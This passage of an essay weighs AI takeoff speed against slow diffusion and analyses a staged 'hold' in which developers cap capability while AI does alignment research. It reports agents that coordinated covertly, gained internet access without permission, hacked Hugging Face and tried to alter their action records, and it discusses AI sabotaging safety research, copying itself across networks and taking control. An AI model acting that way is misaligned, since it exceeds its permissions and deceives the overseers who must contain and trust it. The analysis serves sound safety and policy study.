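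Their argument is strongest for work that needs hospitals, factories or public institutions. If a model designs a good drug, people still need time to test, manufacture and prescribe it. Chan and colleagues likewise accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. These delays give people time to limit how a system is used after a developer has built it, and make an early mistake less likely to be permanent.

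Slow diffusion offers much less protection against a takeoff inside an AI company, because the company builds a system, tests it and uses it to help develop the next one without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. OpenAI's researchers went from using less agent time than human time to using three times as much within a few months. A system that can copy itself across computer networks also would not need wide adoption to cause harm.

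The two views lead to different policies where a limit would mean giving up large benefits. For ordinary products, good permissions and resilient institutions may be enough under either view. For AI that does AI research, someone has to decide how much benefit to give up to guard against a fast takeoff that Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect. Limiting only that use would give up less than a general ban and would still target the feedback loop that could make takeoff fast.

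### Holding capability while AI works on alignment

Developers can also combine limits and alignment in stages. They hold AI in the sweet spot Carlsmith describes, where it is useful but too weak to take control, and put much of its labour into alignment. They move to the next level when they have good evidence that they can do so safely. Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who would largely abandon technical safety research and campaign for restraint alone, but he also thinks even a limited or temporary hold could make a significant difference.

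Suppose a developer is five months ahead and spends the whole lead on safety research. If AI did the research ten times as fast as the company's staff, those five months would produce 50 months' worth of work. But if people still had to do a fifth of the work at their usual speed, mostly checking, the total would be about 18 months' worth. Even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 25. Better ways for people to check the work could therefore add more than a larger AI workforce.

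The developer also has to stop at the right moment, when AI is capable enough to help with the research but not yet able to sabotage it. Suppose this range covers two doublings. At r = 2, it would last nearly seven months if it came at the beginning of the takeoff, but only 13 days if it came at the end. At the end of the takeoff, a developer that waited for clear proof of danger before stopping could pass through the whole range. It would need to choose the stopping point beforehand, using measures that do not yet track danger well.

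AI labour may also be better at advancing capability than at making it safe. TasteVal gave models a fixed problem and a score to improve, and the best model surpassed the human experts. In August 2026, Anthropic tested a different kind of judgement by asking which of two safety research proposals was better. Human researchers agreed with Anthropic's answers 77% of the time, and models did worse. The automated alignment research that has succeeded so far also had a score to improve. A hold that doubled the amount of AI research without improving the models' judgement might mainly produce more of the kind of experiments that models already do well.

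AI agents doing alignment research may themselves misbehave. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on hacking tests. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. A company that put thousands of similar agents to work on alignment would have to contain them while relying on their results.

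A hold must also permit alignment research without letting capability research continue under that label, and Carlsmith sees this as one of its trickiest parts. Many techniques serve both, and chips can move from one project to another in a day. In August, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs of critical hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers moved enough of it to other models to offset about 85% of the reduction. A staged strategy would have to specify where the freed computing power goes, for instance by reserving a share for safety work that outsiders can inspect.

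In the last stage, somebody must decide whether the evidence is good enough to proceed. The company will want to resume, its rivals may be catching up, and much of the evidence will come from the AI systems whose successors need approval. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach aligned AI that fully improves itself. If developers have not agreed beforehand on what would count as success, they may end the hold when their lead runs out, even if the alignment work is unfinished.
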